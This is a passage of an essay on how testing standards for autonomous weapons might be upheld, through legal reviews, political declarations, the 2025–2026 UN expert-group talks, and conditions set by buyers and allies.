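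Costlier precautions took longer to adopt. In 1968 the Pentagon required new nuclear weapons to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a crash or fire. Engineers could not stage the three million accidents needed to test this, so they relied on design features, such as parts that fail early in a fire and break the firing circuit. Old weapons without such features stayed in service, and the United States did not take one type of nuclear missile off its alert bombers over safety worries until 1990.

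Autonomous weapons could have simple limits of the same kind. A drone might be programmed not to attack outside a set area or after a set time, however high a confidence score its software gave a target. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft, lists limits on area and duration and a way to deactivate the weapon. A commander who doesn't want drones attacking the army's own trenches has a reason to use such limits even if the enemy doesn't. The parallel weakens under jamming, because a drone that can't determine its position can't detect whether it has left its area.

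### What could hold standards up

#### Legal reviews

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it conducts its own reviews. A proper review pushes testers to produce evidence, because a lawyer can't say whether a drone distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it mistakes one for the other.

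Outsiders can't check compliance. States don't have to publish their reviews, and only a minority are known to carry them out regularly. The UN draft only encourages a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

#### Political declarations

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. They agree, among other things, that military AI should be rigorously tested for clearly defined uses throughout its life, which is close to what a good test office would ask for. The declaration isn't binding, it has no inspectors, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

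Support for such texts has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at a summit in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states backed a longer document, but China declined. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China refused, according to BTW Media. Endorsements are easy to observe, and a refusal is informative, but a signature doesn't show whether a drone passed its trials.

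#### The UN talks

The most ambitious effort to set international rules has gone through the same convention that sets the failure rate for scattered mines. The UN General Assembly had called on members to finish a set of agreed elements "with a view to future negotiations". The convention's expert group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The draft's wording on testing got softer as agreement approached. Under the December 2025 version, states were to "ensure" that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, partly through testing and realistic simulation. In the final week, the chair changed this so that the weapon's effects only had to be understandable, explaining that understanding itself is hard to ensure. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, also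 records why the chair removed a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. Some delegations could not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

Some changes went the other way. In January some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the talks. By September the draft had provisions on all three, and one delegate praised them, according to a United Nations transcript. But after the adoption, Austria said that a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute.

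States also disagreed about what they had accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the text created no new obligations, that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own duties, and that nobody had to share source code or training data. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. China welcomed the report and supported further work by consensus.

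ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members of the review conference in November agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations. Decisions need consensus, so one state can block them, and activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. These two states have very different tolerance for losses but took the same position, apparently because both are developing these weapons and want to avoid restrictions.

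Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes a further obstacle. Governments want responsible limits, but not ones that a less conscientious enemy could exploit. Verification would ease that fear, but the agreed elements provide for almost none. The December draft leaves investigations of possible violations to each state's own "internal mechanisms". Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether a drone waits for a person's approval, and a software update could change that overnight. To check how well a state had tested the drone, they would also need its trial records, which would reveal to an enemy when the drone fails.

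#### Buyers and shared tests

A buyer can check much more than a diplomat can because it gets the weapon. Allied governments could refuse to buy an autonomous drone unless the manufacturer handed over its trial data, reported later accidents and let the buyer's own testers try to make it fail. The trials of Stark's drone show that a few attempts can quickly expose a poor weapon, although so few can't establish a low failure rate. Such conditions have force if several large buyers insist on them together, but if one is desperate, the manufacturer can sell to that one first. The conditions can stop allies from undercutting one another's standards, but they can't stop Russia or China from doing so, because both make their own weapons.

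NATO members have common standards for judging whether a drone can fly safely, and can use them to accept one another's evidence. Evidence that a drone attacks the right object is harder to share, because results from one country's terrain may not hold in another's. Australia, Britain and the United States began working on this in April 2023 with a joint trial in England, in which their drones looked for military targets together and the teams exchanged and retrained their AI models during flight.

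Partners can check compliance by repeating each other's tests. Rivals would find this much harder, but they could share methods without sharing results. An American engineer can explain how to measure whether repeated failures share a cause without revealing which American weapon has that fault, much as McNaughton described the nuclear lock without revealing a code. Bresnick suggests that Washington and Beijing discuss standards for testing military AI, though he thinks a binding agreement is unlikely. Better methods would help a government even if its rival ignored them.
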